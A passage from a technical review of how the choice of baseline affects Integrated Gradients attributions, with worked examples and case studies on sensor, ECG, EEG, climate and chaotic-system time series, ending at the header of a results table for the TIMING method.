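where f(x) are the model's raw class scores, softmax turns them into probabilities, and H is their entropy. To find it, Tan follows the gradient of the entropy upwards until it stops rising. The baseline doesn't depend on the input being explained, so one search serves every prediction of the same model.

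Tan first tested the idea on small artificial tables in which only certain columns determined the label, so the right attributions were known. IG came closest to them when the baseline was near the entropy maximum. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Tan then removed the pixels with positive attributions and measured how much certainty the model lost. With a fully connected network, the maximum-entropy baseline scored 0.321 and zero scored 0.272. With a convolutional network, zero scored slightly higher, at 0.531 against 0.511. Even the favourable result is partly circular, because Tan replaced the removed pixels with values from the maximum-entropy baseline.

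Another problem is that many inputs can maximise the entropy. Nine equations must hold for ten classes to be equally likely, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels that can vary to satisfy them. The solution the search finds can depend on where it starts. Tan also tried a restricted version in which every pixel has the same value. On the convolutional network, it scored 0.542, better than both the zero baseline and the unrestricted version.

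Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, have the same problem of too many solutions and add a condition to narrow them down. Their neutral baseline is an input for which the model's output equals the threshold at which the user's decision changes, such as a probability of 0.5. For a one-layer model, they also require each feature with a positive weight to be at percentile p of its own distribution, and each feature with a negative weight to be at percentile 1 − p. The algorithm starts at p = 0, where the output is lowest, and raises p until the output reaches the threshold. If a risk model gives heart rate a positive weight and oxygen level a negative one, the baseline might combine the 60th percentile of heart rate with the 40th percentile of oxygen level.

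The earlier model that sums the seven readings 1, 2, 3, 10, 5, 6, 7 and raises an alarm above 20 shows the effect of this condition. If all time steps have the same distribution, the neutral baseline is 20/7, or about 2.9, at every step. The spike then gets an attribution of 7.1, the last reading 4.1 and the first −1.9. The closest point on the same decision boundary, which Morasso and colleagues would use, gave every reading an attribution of 2. Both baselines sum to exactly 20 and both sets of attributions sum to 14, so requiring a neutral output does not determine how the 14 is divided among the readings.

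For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues treat each hidden unit as a small one-layer model and work backwards from the output. This produces a separate baseline for every unit in the first hidden layer of an expanded copy of the network, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of layers. They developed the method for Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can switch from their baseline values to their actual ones. They did not test it with IG.

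Their experiments used 100 synthetic datasets with five features each and a dataset of credit card customers with 23 features. As they removed features, only the neutral baseline brought the model's confidence steadily down to zero. That end point is expected, because the neutral baseline is designed to be an input on which the model is undecided. In a more independent test, they retrained the network without the highest-ranked features. The neutral baseline did best on the credit card data, but sampling baselines from the training data did best on the synthetic data.

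### Counterfactual, learned and latent-space baselines

A counterfactual baseline represents an alternative outcome rather than an absence of information. *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) starts with a reference example from a different class than the input, then changes the input step by step so that the network's internal representation of it approaches that of the reference. The final altered input is the baseline, and the steps leading to it form the integration path. Expected gradients would use the reference itself as the baseline and connect it to the input with a straight line.

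This requires choosing a reference, and the explanation depends on that choice. For example, the parts of a heart recording that separate atrial fibrillation from a normal rhythm aren't necessarily the parts that separate it from another arrhythmia. The user also has to choose a step size and a layer whose representations should match.

In Martino and Tschiatschek's tests on photographs, *IG2* scored worse than plain IG on insertion for all six classifiers and on deletion for five. It scored better than plain IG for all six on a version of the deletion test that also accounts for the sizes of the attributions. Martino and Tschiatschek developed a competing method, but their results still give little reason to think that a counterfactual baseline is better in general.

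*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) also learns baseline values directly, by minimising a loss function, again for Shapley values. With one existing baseline, a capital gain of zero appeared to be strong evidence that a person's income was above $50,000. To check the learned values, the paper builds a decision tree for MNIST whose structure gives the correct Shapley values. The learned baseline produced values closer to the correct ones than the alternatives did. This comparison is stronger evidence than a removal test, but it covers only a simple tree.

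Latent-space baselines are meant to avoid the nearly flat line produced by averaging misaligned heartbeats. A second network learns to compress each input into a short code, and the set of possible codes is its latent space. Averaging codes and turning the result back into an input can give a more realistic baseline than averaging the inputs. In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) applied such methods to digits and to RNA splicing, in which a cell cuts and rejoins RNA. They report more informative features than with the original IG. Their attributions pointed to the protein A1CF as a key regulator of splicing in the liver, and separate data on where the protein binds supported this.

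*Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models* applies the method to gene activity in tumours. The baseline is the median of healthy tissue samples in the latent space, and the path from it to each tumour is a straight line in the original space. The analyst chose healthy tissue as the comparison, and the latent space only determined what a typical healthy sample looks like.

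The new assumption is that the second network represents the data well. Martino and Tschiatschek tested a related method, Manifold Integrated Gradients, whose path runs through the latent space of an image generator. It had a worse deletion score than plain IG on all six classifiers. In their setup, the path also ended at the generator's reconstruction of the photograph rather than the original, so the attributions were for a slightly different image.

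### A path through the model's outputs

Martino and Tschiatschek's own method, FRInGe, specifies the baseline as a model output. They use equal probabilities for all classes to represent "no information" and draw a path from the model's prediction to that point. The path is the shortest one under the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how distinguishable two probability distributions are. To compute it, they take the square root of every probability, which places each distribution on a sphere, and follow a great circle between the two. With two classes, the halfway point between a 99% prediction and an even split is about 82%, whereas a plain average would give 74.5%.

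The algorithm then starts from the input and changes it in small steps so that the model's prediction follows this path. At every step, it multiplies the change in each pixel by the gradient of the class score. It then sums these products for each pixel and reverses the sign to get the pixel's attribution.

The image at which the algorithm ends is still a baseline, and the model may not be fully undecided there. Limiting the size of the steps is meant to keep the integration accurate, but it usually leaves the final prediction further from the target. Even without this limit, ResNet-50's predictions on the final images were on average only about as uncertain as an even choice among 90 of the 1,000 classes. With the limit, the attributions for ResNet-50 missed the sum that completeness requires by about 42%, compared with 1% for the smaller ResNet-18.

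On about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, FRInGe beat ten other methods on five of six classifiers, using an insertion score that also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the recovery in the model's confidence. On ResNet-18, FRInGe scored 0.597 and IG scored 0.443. On the ordinary insertion and deletion scores, a version of IG that gradually sharpens a blurred image did better than FRInGe, possibly because these tests also remove pixels by blurring them. FRInGe took 44 to 319 seconds per image, while IG with 300 steps took 2 to 15 seconds on the same hardware.

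### Can a baseline fitted to the model mislead?

A network's output can change completely when every input value changes by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call such changes adversarial. An algorithm that searches for an input with a certain output may find an adversarial change instead of a meaningful absence of signal.

Suppose a model adds up 10,000 standardised readings, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and converts the total into a probability. The total for the current recording is 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. Shifting every reading by 0.05 against the sign of its weight lowers the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5, so the probability drops to 50%, although the recording looks the same. With this shifted recording as the baseline, IG gives every reading an attribution of 0.0005, whatever the recording contains. These attributions satisfy completeness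 but don't show which part of the signal mattered.

Something similar happened when Martino and Tschiatschek simplified their method by removing the terms that keep changes to the image smooth and following the plain gradient. In their example photograph, the model became much less certain although the picture looked almost the same, and the attributions were speckled. Across the full set of images on ResNet-18, this version's insertion score was 0.358. Adding only the Fisher–Rao geometry gave 0.347, and adding the smoothness terms as well gave 0.492. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from an assumption about what images look like, not from the model's outputs.

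One could reply to this objection with Tan's argument that the baseline should be uninformative to the model, rather than to people or relative to the data, because IG is meant to explain the model. A black image, for instance, is a poor baseline for a network that distinguishes black images from white ones. But someone who asks why the network flagged a recording usually wants to know about the recording. A baseline that differs from it only by faint speckle doesn't help with that, even if it shows that the speckle makes the network's output uncertain. Tan's baseline avoids the worst case because the search for it doesn't depend on the input being explained, but it could still contain patterns that matter only to that network.

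Restricting the search for a baseline is a more effective reply. Izzo and colleagues allow only matching percentiles, latent-space methods allow only inputs that a second network can produce, and Martino and Tschiatschek allow only smooth changes. Each restriction makes adversarial baselines less likely, but the trained model doesn't determine which restriction to choose.

None of this resolves the problem that a model can be undecided for different reasons. A recording with no signs of illness and one with strong signs of two illnesses might both produce even probabilities, but only the first resembles missing information. Errors in the model can also end up in the baseline. If a network has wrongly learned to associate the hum of one hospital's equipment with illness, the input at which it is undecided may contain some of that hum. IG would then give the hum less credit than with a silent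 baseline, which would partly hide the error.

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue that the output should play no part in choosing the baseline. Their main example is DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects. It still outputs boxes and class scores when given a black image, so a neutral input does not produce a neutral output. They reject the original advice that the output at the baseline should be near zero, and say it only seemed to work because classifiers turn their scores into probabilities. They would let users pick any input as the baseline, as long as they present the result as explaining the difference between two outputs by the difference between two inputs.

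That last point is sound, and it applies to every method in this section. Cui and Fan's preference for an all-black image is less convincing. They argue that both people and models measure pixel values from zero, but many networks receive standardised pixels, for which zero means average brightness. They also judge explanations by how closely the attributions sum to the difference in output, a test that any baseline can pass. Current practice does give some support to their complaint about neglect. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, also from 2026, uses a black baseline for all path methods in its main experiments and calls this standard practice.

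### What has been tested on sequences

Most of the evidence for these methods on sequences comes from biology. Jha and colleagues tested latent-space baselines on RNA splicing, and *CREsted* uses shuffled baselines for DNA. Tan tested on images and tables of artificial data. Izzo and colleagues tested only on tables and left recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, for future work. The *IG2* scores given above are for photographs.

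FRInGe has only been tested on images, and its smoothness terms would need rethinking for other data. In a heart recording, a penalty on sharp changes would discourage the narrow peak of each beat, which may be what the model uses. For text, Martino and Tschiatschek suggest applying the method to token embeddings with a different restriction, but they have not tried it. They also note that points along the path may not correspond to actual words.

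## How does the baseline change what a time series model appears to use?

Papers that apply IG to a time series often use only one baseline, so readers can't tell how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the baseline. Franz and colleagues compared three baselines on the same networks in their study of wing pressure and beam damage. With two of the baselines, a few sensors and recurring patterns over time seemed to matter most. With the third, the scores were small and scattered. The researchers also ran the networks on the baselines themselves, which helps explain the difference.

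### Three baselines for the same sensors

The networks assign each recording to one of six classes: an intact beam, an intact beam with an added mass, and a beam with a cut of one of four depths, up to half its width. Franz and colleagues trained separate networks for two angles between the wing section and the wind, 0° and 8°. On average, the networks classified 91.6% of the test recordings correctly at 0° and 89.2% at 8°.

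The zero baseline sets every reading to zero. The offset-removed baseline subtracts each sensor's mean over the 1.5 seconds, which leaves only the fluctuations. The channel-mean baseline holds each sensor at its mean, which leaves only the constant differences between sensors.

The paper describes the zero baseline as ambient pressure, with no wind load on the wing. This is doubtful because the networks receive standardised recordings, in which zero is the average. The standardisation must use one mean for all 37 sensors, since otherwise every sensor's mean would be zero and the channel-mean baseline would equal the zero baseline. Zero therefore probably represents the average pressure over all sensors during the recording.

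With the zero baseline and the 0° network, the highest scores went to sensors 14, 15 and 16, which sit next to each other at the leading edge (the front) of the wing section. The scores came in bursts. In one example recording, sensors 15 and 16 each had three bursts of mostly positive scores, and sensor 14 had four bursts of mostly negative ones. The offset-removed baseline gave nearly the same map. With the channel-mean baseline, high scores spread over sensors 11 to 26 and fell on isolated time steps. The sensors' total scores over time were mostly between −0.5 and 0.5, compared with about −2 to 2 for the other two baselines.

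Much of this follows from the first factor in the IG formula, the input minus the baseline. Suppose one sensor reads 9, 11, 9 and 11, for a mean of 10.

| Baseline | Baseline values | Input minus baseline | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 40 |
| Offset removed | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 |
| Channel mean | 10, 10, 10, 10 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0 |

When a sensor's offset is large compared with its fluctuations, the zero and offset-removed baselines differ from the input by similar amounts, which helps explain why the two maps looked alike. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the result doesn't depend on the baseline.

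With the offset-removed baseline, the difference between input and baseline is the same at every time step, so any change in a sensor's scores over time must come from the average gradient. The bursts at 0° show that this network's sensitivity rises and falls during the recording. At 8° the scores were almost constant over time, so that network seems to respond to each sensor's general level. The baseline already contains the fluctuations and the path adds only the constant offset, so a burst is not credit for a fluctuation at that moment, although it is easy to mistake for one.

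With the channel-mean baseline, the input differs from the baseline only by its fluctuations around the mean, which are small and change sign whenever the signal crosses the mean. Measurement noise also makes up a larger share of this difference, which may explain the scatter. For example, noise of 0.5 is 5% of an offset of 10 but half of a fluctuation of 1. Franz and colleagues also attribute the scatter to the baseline, because a physical process should last longer than a single time step of a hundredth of a second.

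The totals per sensor are small partly because a sensor's fluctuations around its own mean always sum to zero. If the average gradient is the same at every time step, the sensor's total attribution is exactly zero, even if individual time steps have large scores. The 8° network comes close to this case. Small totals with this baseline are therefore poor evidence that a network ignores fluctuations.

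The paper does not explain sensor 14's negative scores. They may arise because the network compares neighbouring sensors. Suppose it multiplies the difference between two readings, 2.0 and 1.9, by 5. With a zero baseline, the sensors get attributions of 10 and −9.5, which sum to only 0.5. With a baseline of 1.9 for both sensors, they get 0.5 and 0. Some cancellation of this kind must occur in the wing study. Its networks output probabilities, so all attributions for a recording can sum to at most 1, and a sensor with a total near 2 must be offset by negative totals for other sensors.

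### Running the network on the baseline

IG explains the difference between a model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, so it helps to know what the model outputs for the baseline. Franz and colleagues replaced every test recording with its baseline and measured how often the trained networks still predicted the right class. They also trained new networks on the reduced recordings.

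| Recordings | Network | Accuracy at 0° | Accuracy at 8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Original | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| All zeros | Original | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Offset removed | Original | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Channel means | Original | 50.4% | 62.0% |
| Offset removed | Newly trained | 47.4% | 34.8% |
| Channel means | Newly trained | 86.5% | 83.7% |

When every recording is replaced with zeros, any network would be right for one in six recordings, because it gives them all the same answer and the six classes are equally common. Recordings with only their offsets removed still differ from each other, so their result shows whether a network can use the fluctuations that remain. The original networks could not use these fluctuations once the offsets were gone.

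The fluctuations still contain some information about damage, since new networks trained on them did better than chance, and nearly three times better at 0°. The original networks were trained only on recordings with offsets, so they may have failed because recordings without offsets were out-of-distribution.

The same problem affects the channel-mean baseline. The original 0° network's accuracy dropped from 91.6% to 50.4% when each sensor's signal was replaced by its mean, so removing the fluctuations turned a correct answer into a wrong one for at least 41% of the test recordings. This fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that fluctuations contribute only marginally. If a recording changes class when it loses its fluctuations, completeness requires the attributions computed from the channel-mean baseline to sum to a substantial amount, even if each of the 5,550 scores is small. But some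 of these errors may have occurred because flat signals were unfamiliar to the network, as a newly trained network reached 86.5% on the means alone.

The new networks' accuracies reflect what information the data contain rather than what the original networks used. They support the paper's conclusion that constant differences between sensors contain most of the information about damage. The size of the accuracy gap between means and fluctuations is less certain, because the paper used a fully connected network for the means and a convolutional one for the fluctuations, and a different design might extract more from the fluctuations. There is evidence, which the attribution maps alone would not have provided, that both original networks needed the offsets and that the 0° network also depended considerably on realistic fluctuations.

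Running the model on the baseline takes little computation. When an attribution map has small scores, this check can show that the model's outputs for the input and the baseline differ little. It can also show that the model handles the baseline badly, though it doesn't identify the right baseline.

### Subtracting one heartbeat from another

Getnet and colleagues' network uses three ECG signals to identify which of seven activities, from sitting to running, a person is doing. They recorded 54 people, and the network was right 98.5% of the time. Their resting baseline is a recording of someone sitting, which they shift in time to match the recording being explained.

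In an ECG, each heartbeat usually begins with a small bump called the P wave. A tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex follows as the main chambers contract, and then a broader T wave as they recover. If the baseline's spikes fell on the quiet stretches of the input, the subtraction would create large differences unrelated to the activity. To avoid this, the method tries every shift p within one heartbeat and chooses the one with the largest value of

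|Σₖ tₖ × bₖ₊ₚ|

where t is the recording to be explained, b is the resting recording, and k counts the samples. Samples that leave one end reappear at the other, so this is a circular cross-correlation. For example, let the input be (0, 0, 5, 1) and the resting recording (5, 1, 0, 0). The four possible shifts give sums of 0, 5, 26 and 5, so the method shifts the baseline by two samples. The tall values account for 25 of the 26, and in a real ECG the QRS complexes, as the tallest part of the beat, will usually dominate the match.

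IG then gave low scores to the QRS complex for almost all activities. Getnet and colleagues also divided the time between successive spikes into four equal parts and averaged the scores in each. The second and third parts, which roughly contain the T and P waves, nearly always scored higher than the first and fourth, which share the QRS complex. Getnet and colleagues attribute this to exercise, which changes the QRS complex least and tends to make the P wave disappear and the T wave grow.

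The baseline could produce this result by itself. Suppose the P wave, QRS complex and T wave have heights of 1, 10 and 2 at rest and 0, 10 and 4 during a walk, and a linear model adds up the three heights. The attributions for the walking beat are 0, 10 and 4 with a zero baseline, and −1, 0 and 2 with the aligned resting beat as the baseline. The model weights all three heights equally, but the resting baseline gives the QRS complex an attribution of zero because its height is the same in both recordings. The paper explains the low scores by low gradients, but a small difference between input and baseline would give the same scores even if the gradient were large.

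This explanation works best when the two heart rates are similar, because the method shifts the resting recording without stretching it and can't align every beat when the rates differ. For example, resting spikes are 0.8 seconds apart at 75 beats per minute, while walking spikes are 0.6 seconds apart at 100 beats per minute. If two spikes coincide, the next two coincide 2.4 seconds later. The walking spikes in between fall on quieter parts of the baseline, where the difference is large. A low score on those spikes must come from a low gradient, as the paper claims.

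The mismatch also creates an artefact. The resting spikes at 0.8 and 1.6 seconds fall one third and two thirds of the way through a walking beat, in the second and third of its four parts. These baseline spikes cause large differences there, but averaging counts them towards the T and P waves. The method could therefore favour these waves whether or not the beats align well.

Getnet and colleagues don't run IG with the zero baseline they reject, so their results can't show how much of the finding depends on the resting heartbeat. A more direct test would replace only the P and T waves with resting ones and see whether the network still recognises the activity, then do the same for the QRS complex. Until someone does this, the finding is best understood as a comparison with sitting: the network seems to respond to changes in the P and T waves more than to changes in the QRS complex. This doesn't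 mean that it could do without the QRS complex, whose spacing shows the heart rate. (The paper's separate scores for pairs of ECG signals, which it rescales to force completeness, don't settle this either.)

### Stable channels, unstable moments

Šarčević and Frid found in their EEG study that electrode rankings were stable across baselines, which might suggest that the baseline matters little, although they describe their baselines inconsistently. They compared whole rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of electrodes in the same order and 0 when half the pairs disagree. They also measured the overlap among the top one, three and five electrodes. Both measures showed good agreement, but the paper reports them only in a chart.

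The study also found that attributions at individual moments were unstable across subjects and across the five networks trained on different parts of the data, and showed no consistent short patterns. It didn't report how the scores over time changed with the baseline, so it can't show that electrode rankings survive a change of baseline while patterns over time don't.

Another comparison in the paper suggests that even the ranking of electrodes may depend on the baseline. IG's ranking agreed closely with those of two methods that need no baseline of this kind, with a tau of 0.93 and 0.89. Šarčević and Frid also used Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, with 40 real training segments as baselines. Its ranking agreed much less with the others, with a tau between 0.36 and 0.44, which means that it ranked about 30% of electrode pairs in the opposite order.

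Šarčević and Frid attribute such disagreements to the methods' different assumptions, but the baselines differed too. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, found that IG and Deep SHAP gave almost identical results on a climate model when both used the same baseline. They warned that methods can seem to disagree when their baselines differ. Their network was small and nearly linear, so the two methods might still differ on EEGs with the same baseline. Running IG with the 40 training segments as baselines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the baseline.

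### Different baselines, different comparisons

Mamalakis and colleagues trained their network on climate simulations. It takes a map of one year's average temperatures at 10,512 points and predicts that year's global average temperature without natural fluctuations such as El Niño. The input has no time dimension, but three of the four baselines are other years or periods, so the study shows how the choice of reference period matters. For a simulated map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4 °C.

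| Baseline | Output there | Sum of attributions | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55° south and 55° north, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

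With a baseline of zeros, the attributions explain why the Earth is at 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C, and much of the credit goes to the warm tropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, they explain 1.3 °C of warming, and much of the deep tropics no longer gets credit. The Himalayas, which get little credit with the zero baseline, now get a great deal. The zero baseline would therefore mislead someone who wanted to know where the network detects climate change, even though the calculation is correct.

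The comparison with 2025 also suggests that the network made little use of the El Niño pattern in the eastern Pacific. The simulated 2025 had a strong El Niño pattern there that 2022 lacked, so the input and baseline differed greatly. The attributions were still small, so the average gradient must have been small. A low score is more informative where the input and baseline clearly differ, as they do here, than where they are the same.

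In the wing study, the choice of baseline determined whether IG attributed predictions to a sensor's offset or to its fluctuations, even though the six classes stayed the same. This is a counterexample to what Mamalakis and colleagues argued, which was that the choice of baseline matters less for classifiers, because the classes already define the alternatives, and that a single baseline without information should be enough.

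An early application of IG to time series shows how a default baseline can affect an estimate of a model's memory. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict a river's daily flow from the previous 365 days of weather. They used IG to estimate how many past days influenced each prediction. For a river fed partly by snow, the estimate was below about 20 days in summer and reached 140 to 150 days in spring. This is plausible because winter snow reaches the river only when it melts.

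Kratzert and colleagues standardised their inputs and used a baseline of all zeros, which represents a year in which every day has average weather. Suppose the yearly mean temperature is 5 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C. A normal winter day at −5 °C is then 1.25 standard deviations below the baseline, and the model's response to ordinary winter cold counts as influence. If the baseline were the usual weather for each date, the same day would match it, and only an unusually cold or snowy winter would count as influence. The estimate of up to 150 days might then change. They tried only the zero baseline, so the size of the effect is unknown.

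### Which states of a chaotic system matter?

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) changed the baseline for the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations are known. The system is a simple model of a heated fluid, with three variables, x, y and z. Its state traces a butterfly-shaped path, circling in one wing for a while before crossing to the other. The researchers trained a network to predict the state a short time ahead and applied IG at thousands of points along the path. At each point, they added up the absolute attributions for the three predicted variables.

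When the baseline was the system's average state, the two wings looked about equally important, and all three variables had little importance near the centre. When the baseline was an extreme state at the far edge of the left wing, importance was close to zero near that edge and grew towards the centre and the right wing.

One of the Lorenz equations shows why. In it, x changes at a rate of 10(y − x), so the gradient of that rate is 10 with respect to y and −10 with respect to x at every state. The attributions below are for this rate at two states, one near the centre and one far out on the left.

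| State (x, y) | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (−15, −15) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −10 for x, 10 for y | −160 for x, 160 for y |
| (−14, −14) | 140 for x, −140 for y | −10 for x, 10 for y |

The equation depends on x and y in the same way far out on the left as it does near the centre, but the variables seem to matter most on the far left with one baseline and near the centre with the other.

The average-state baseline is particularly misleading about the centre. A small change in x or y there can send the system into the other wing, and the plain gradient is largest there. But IG gives x and y little credit at the centre because they are close to their averages. Someone using this map to find the states where a forecast is fragile would conclude that the centre is unimportant. When Higgs and colleagues computed Shapley values with nearby states as the background, x and y again became important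 around the centre, as with the plain gradient. They changed the method as well as the background, but the result fits the explanation that IG gave x and y little credit because they were close to the average state.

IG attributions would depend on the baseline even if the network modeled the Lorenz system perfectly. Higgs and colleagues also applied the IG formula to the exact derivatives of the Lorenz equations, and the results largely agreed with IG on the network.

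### Finding channels that are known to matter

In most of these studies, nobody knows which parts of the input the model should use. In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) created artificial data for which this is known. In one dataset, only 20 of the 40 channels can contain the short waves that determine the class. Another has a single channel with 20,000 time points, and only the first 10,000 can contain such waves.

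They compared an all-zero baseline with one made by averaging the training recordings within each class and then averaging the class means. Their classifier doesn't provide gradients, so instead of IG they used feature ablation and Shapley values estimated by sampling. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and measures the change in output. For a linear model, both methods give the same attributions as IG with the same baseline. After scoring the features, they used an automatic rule to keep those that scored clearly higher than the rest.

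| Method | Baseline | Informative channels found (of 20) | Informative time points found (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | Zeros | 4 | 6,000 |
| Feature ablation | Class averages | 19 | 9,000 |
| Shapley sampling | Zeros | 2 | 3,000 |
| Shapley sampling | Class averages | 9 | 10,000 |

None of the combinations selected an uninformative channel or time point, so the zero baseline's errors were all omissions. Some of these may come from the selection rule, which stops early if a few channels score far above the others, even when the remaining informative channels still rank above the uninformative ones. The omissions still reduced accuracy. New classifiers trained on the channels selected by feature ablation were right 73.5% of the time when the baseline was class averages and 58.6% when it was zeros.

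On four real datasets with many channels, class averages did not consistently beat zeros. Their mean accuracy was higher with Shapley sampling (69.2% against 66.6%) but lower with feature ablation (66.5% against 68.9%). Serramazza and colleagues attribute the feature ablation result mainly to one dataset of people lifting weights. On five real datasets with a single channel, class averages did better with both methods. A baseline made from the data seems a reasonable choice for this purpose, but the large gap on the artificial channels cannot be used to predict results on real ones.

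### When the finding changes and when only its scale does

In a linear model, changing the baseline rescales the map without changing its pattern if it multiplies every feature's distance from the baseline by the same number. The climate study came close to this case when it used the averages of 1850–1880 and 2070–2100 as baselines. The two maps had opposite signs, and the total was twice as large for the later period. They highlighted mostly the same regions, probably because the simulated warming has a similar pattern before and after 2022, so both baselines lead to the same conclusion about where the network detects warming. In a nonlinear network, the gradients along the two paths could still differ, so proportional distances make a stable map likely but don't guarantee it.

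A ranking of sensors can stay the same under larger changes in the baseline, because summing or averaging over time removes the differences between moments. In the wing study, the leading-edge sensors scored highest with all three baselines, even though the channel means and the zero baseline are at very different distances from the input, so the finding is fairly robust. But pressure at the leading edge may have both larger offsets and larger fluctuations than elsewhere, which would raise its scores with every baseline. Where the distance from the baseline isn't close to zero, dividing each attribution by it gives the average gradient, which would show whether the network is also more sensitive to those sensors.

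The finding changes when one baseline shares a property with the input and another doesn't. The channel-mean baseline has the same offsets as the recording, so IG can't credit the offsets, even though the networks fail without them. The same happens to the QRS complex when the baseline is a well-aligned resting heartbeat, and to x and y near the centre when it is the average Lorenz state. In each case, a low score could mean that the model ignores the feature or that the baseline already contains it. The leading-edge sensors mattered most with every baseline that Franz and colleagues tried. However, the conclusion that the fluctuations matter little depends on the channel-mean baseline, and the drop in accuracy from 91.6% to 50.4% is a reason to doubt it.

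## Do versions of the method made for time series remove the problem?

Several researchers have adapted IG to time series, mostly because the usual zero baseline causes problems. Their methods compare the input with more realistic series, or attribute the output to something other than single readings, but each still needs a baseline.

Jang and colleagues make two complaints about the zero baseline. First, IG shrinks all time steps together, so it never runs the model on a series with one time step missing and the others intact. Second, the shrunken series may be out-of-distribution. A network trained only on heartbeats of normal height may respond unpredictably to one at a tenth of that height, so its gradients there may mean little.

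The first complaint needs qualifying, because IG does measure the effect of breaking relations between time steps, but only for tiny changes around each scaled-down copy. This is because a gradient measures the effect of changing one time step while the others stay fixed. The second complaint is more serious for some data than for others. If the inputs are standardised, shrinking a series moves it towards the average, and the shrunken series may be ordinary for a room temperature but not for a heartbeat.

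### Keeping random segments in place

Jang and colleagues' method, TIMING, keeps random segments of the series at their true values and runs IG on the rest. Let xᵢ be the reading of one channel at one time step. A random mask M gives each reading a 1 if it moves and a 0 if it stays. At position α on the path, a moving reading has the value αxᵢ and a fixed reading keeps the value xᵢ. If z(α, M) is the resulting series, the attribution is

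TIMINGᵢ = xᵢ × E[ ∫₀¹ ∂F(z(α, M))/∂xᵢ dα | Mᵢ = 1 ]

E is the average over random masks, and the condition Mᵢ = 1 restricts it to masks in which reading i moves. Running full IG for every mask would be slow, so the method draws a new mask at each point along a single path. This takes about as much computation as ordinary IG.

By default, TIMING holds 50 segments fixed, each 10 to 48 time steps long and within a single channel. On hospital records with 32 measurements over 48 hours, this keeps about 60% of the readings fixed at any one point on the path.

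The earlier model that multiplies two time steps shows the effect of the averaging when the input is (2, 3) and each time step is equally likely to move or stay.

| Steps that move | Baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Only x₁ | (0, 3) | 6 | not counted |
| Only x₂ | (2, 0) | not counted | 6 |
| Average | | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The attributions sum to 9, although the output is only 6, so TIMING does not satisfy completeness. A fixed reading equals its baseline value and gets an attribution of 0, but the condition Mᵢ = 1 leaves these zeros out. If TIMING included them, along with the case in which neither step moves, each time step would get 2.25. The attributions would then sum to 4.5, which is the output (6) minus the average output at the four baselines (1.5), as in expected gradients. But random segments cover the middle of a series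 more often than its ends, so including the zeros would lower the scores in the middle for no good reason.

TIMING addresses the first complaint by running the model on series in which the values at some time points are scaled down and the rest are unchanged. It addresses the second less well. Its altered series are closer to the input than plain IG's, but they can jump abruptly where an unchanged segment meets a scaled-down one, and real recordings may contain no such jumps.

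TIMING still uses a baseline of zero for every reading that changes along the integration path. Like IG with a zero baseline, it multiplies by xᵢ, so it assigns zero attribution to a failed sensor that reads a constant zero, whichever masks are used.

### A score in which opposite effects do not cancel

Jang and colleagues object that opposite effects cancel when a test removes the highest-ranked readings together. Suppose that removing reading A lowers the predicted risk of death by 0.30, removing B raises it by 0.30, and removing either C or D lowers it by 0.05. A method that correctly ranks A and B first scores 0, while one that ranks C and D first scores 0.10.

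Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes the readings one at a time and adds up the absolute changes:

CPD = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, for k from 0 to K − 1

Here xₖ is the series after removing the k readings with the largest absolute attributions, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. With two classes, every change counts twice, because one class gains what the other loses. If the effects are additive, A and B score 1.2, and C and D score 0.2.

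The cancelling is a real problem on the hospital data. When Jang and colleagues ranked readings by the absolute value of their IG attributions and removed the top 10% at once, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. When they ranked the same attributions with the most positive first, only 85.5% did. This made IG look better than Extrmask, which trains a mask to find important readings and left 93.0% of predictions unchanged. On CPD, however, the absolute ranking scored better, by 0.342 to 0.248.

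CPD has its own weakness because it counts changes in the network's output in any direction. If the altered series becomes so strange that the output fluctuates, those fluctuations also raise the score.

### How much TIMING gains

In the main test, a recurrent network predicts whether the patient will die in hospital for each of 22,988 intensive care stays. The other datasets cover physical activity, faults in simulated boilers, epileptic seizures, silicon wafer manufacturing and freezer power use. The table gives the CPD when removed readings are replaced with zeros and when they are replaced with averages. The first row shows results for removing 50 readings, and the other rows show results for removing 10%.

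| Data | IG, zeros | TIMING, zeros | Gain | IG, averages | TIMING, averages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
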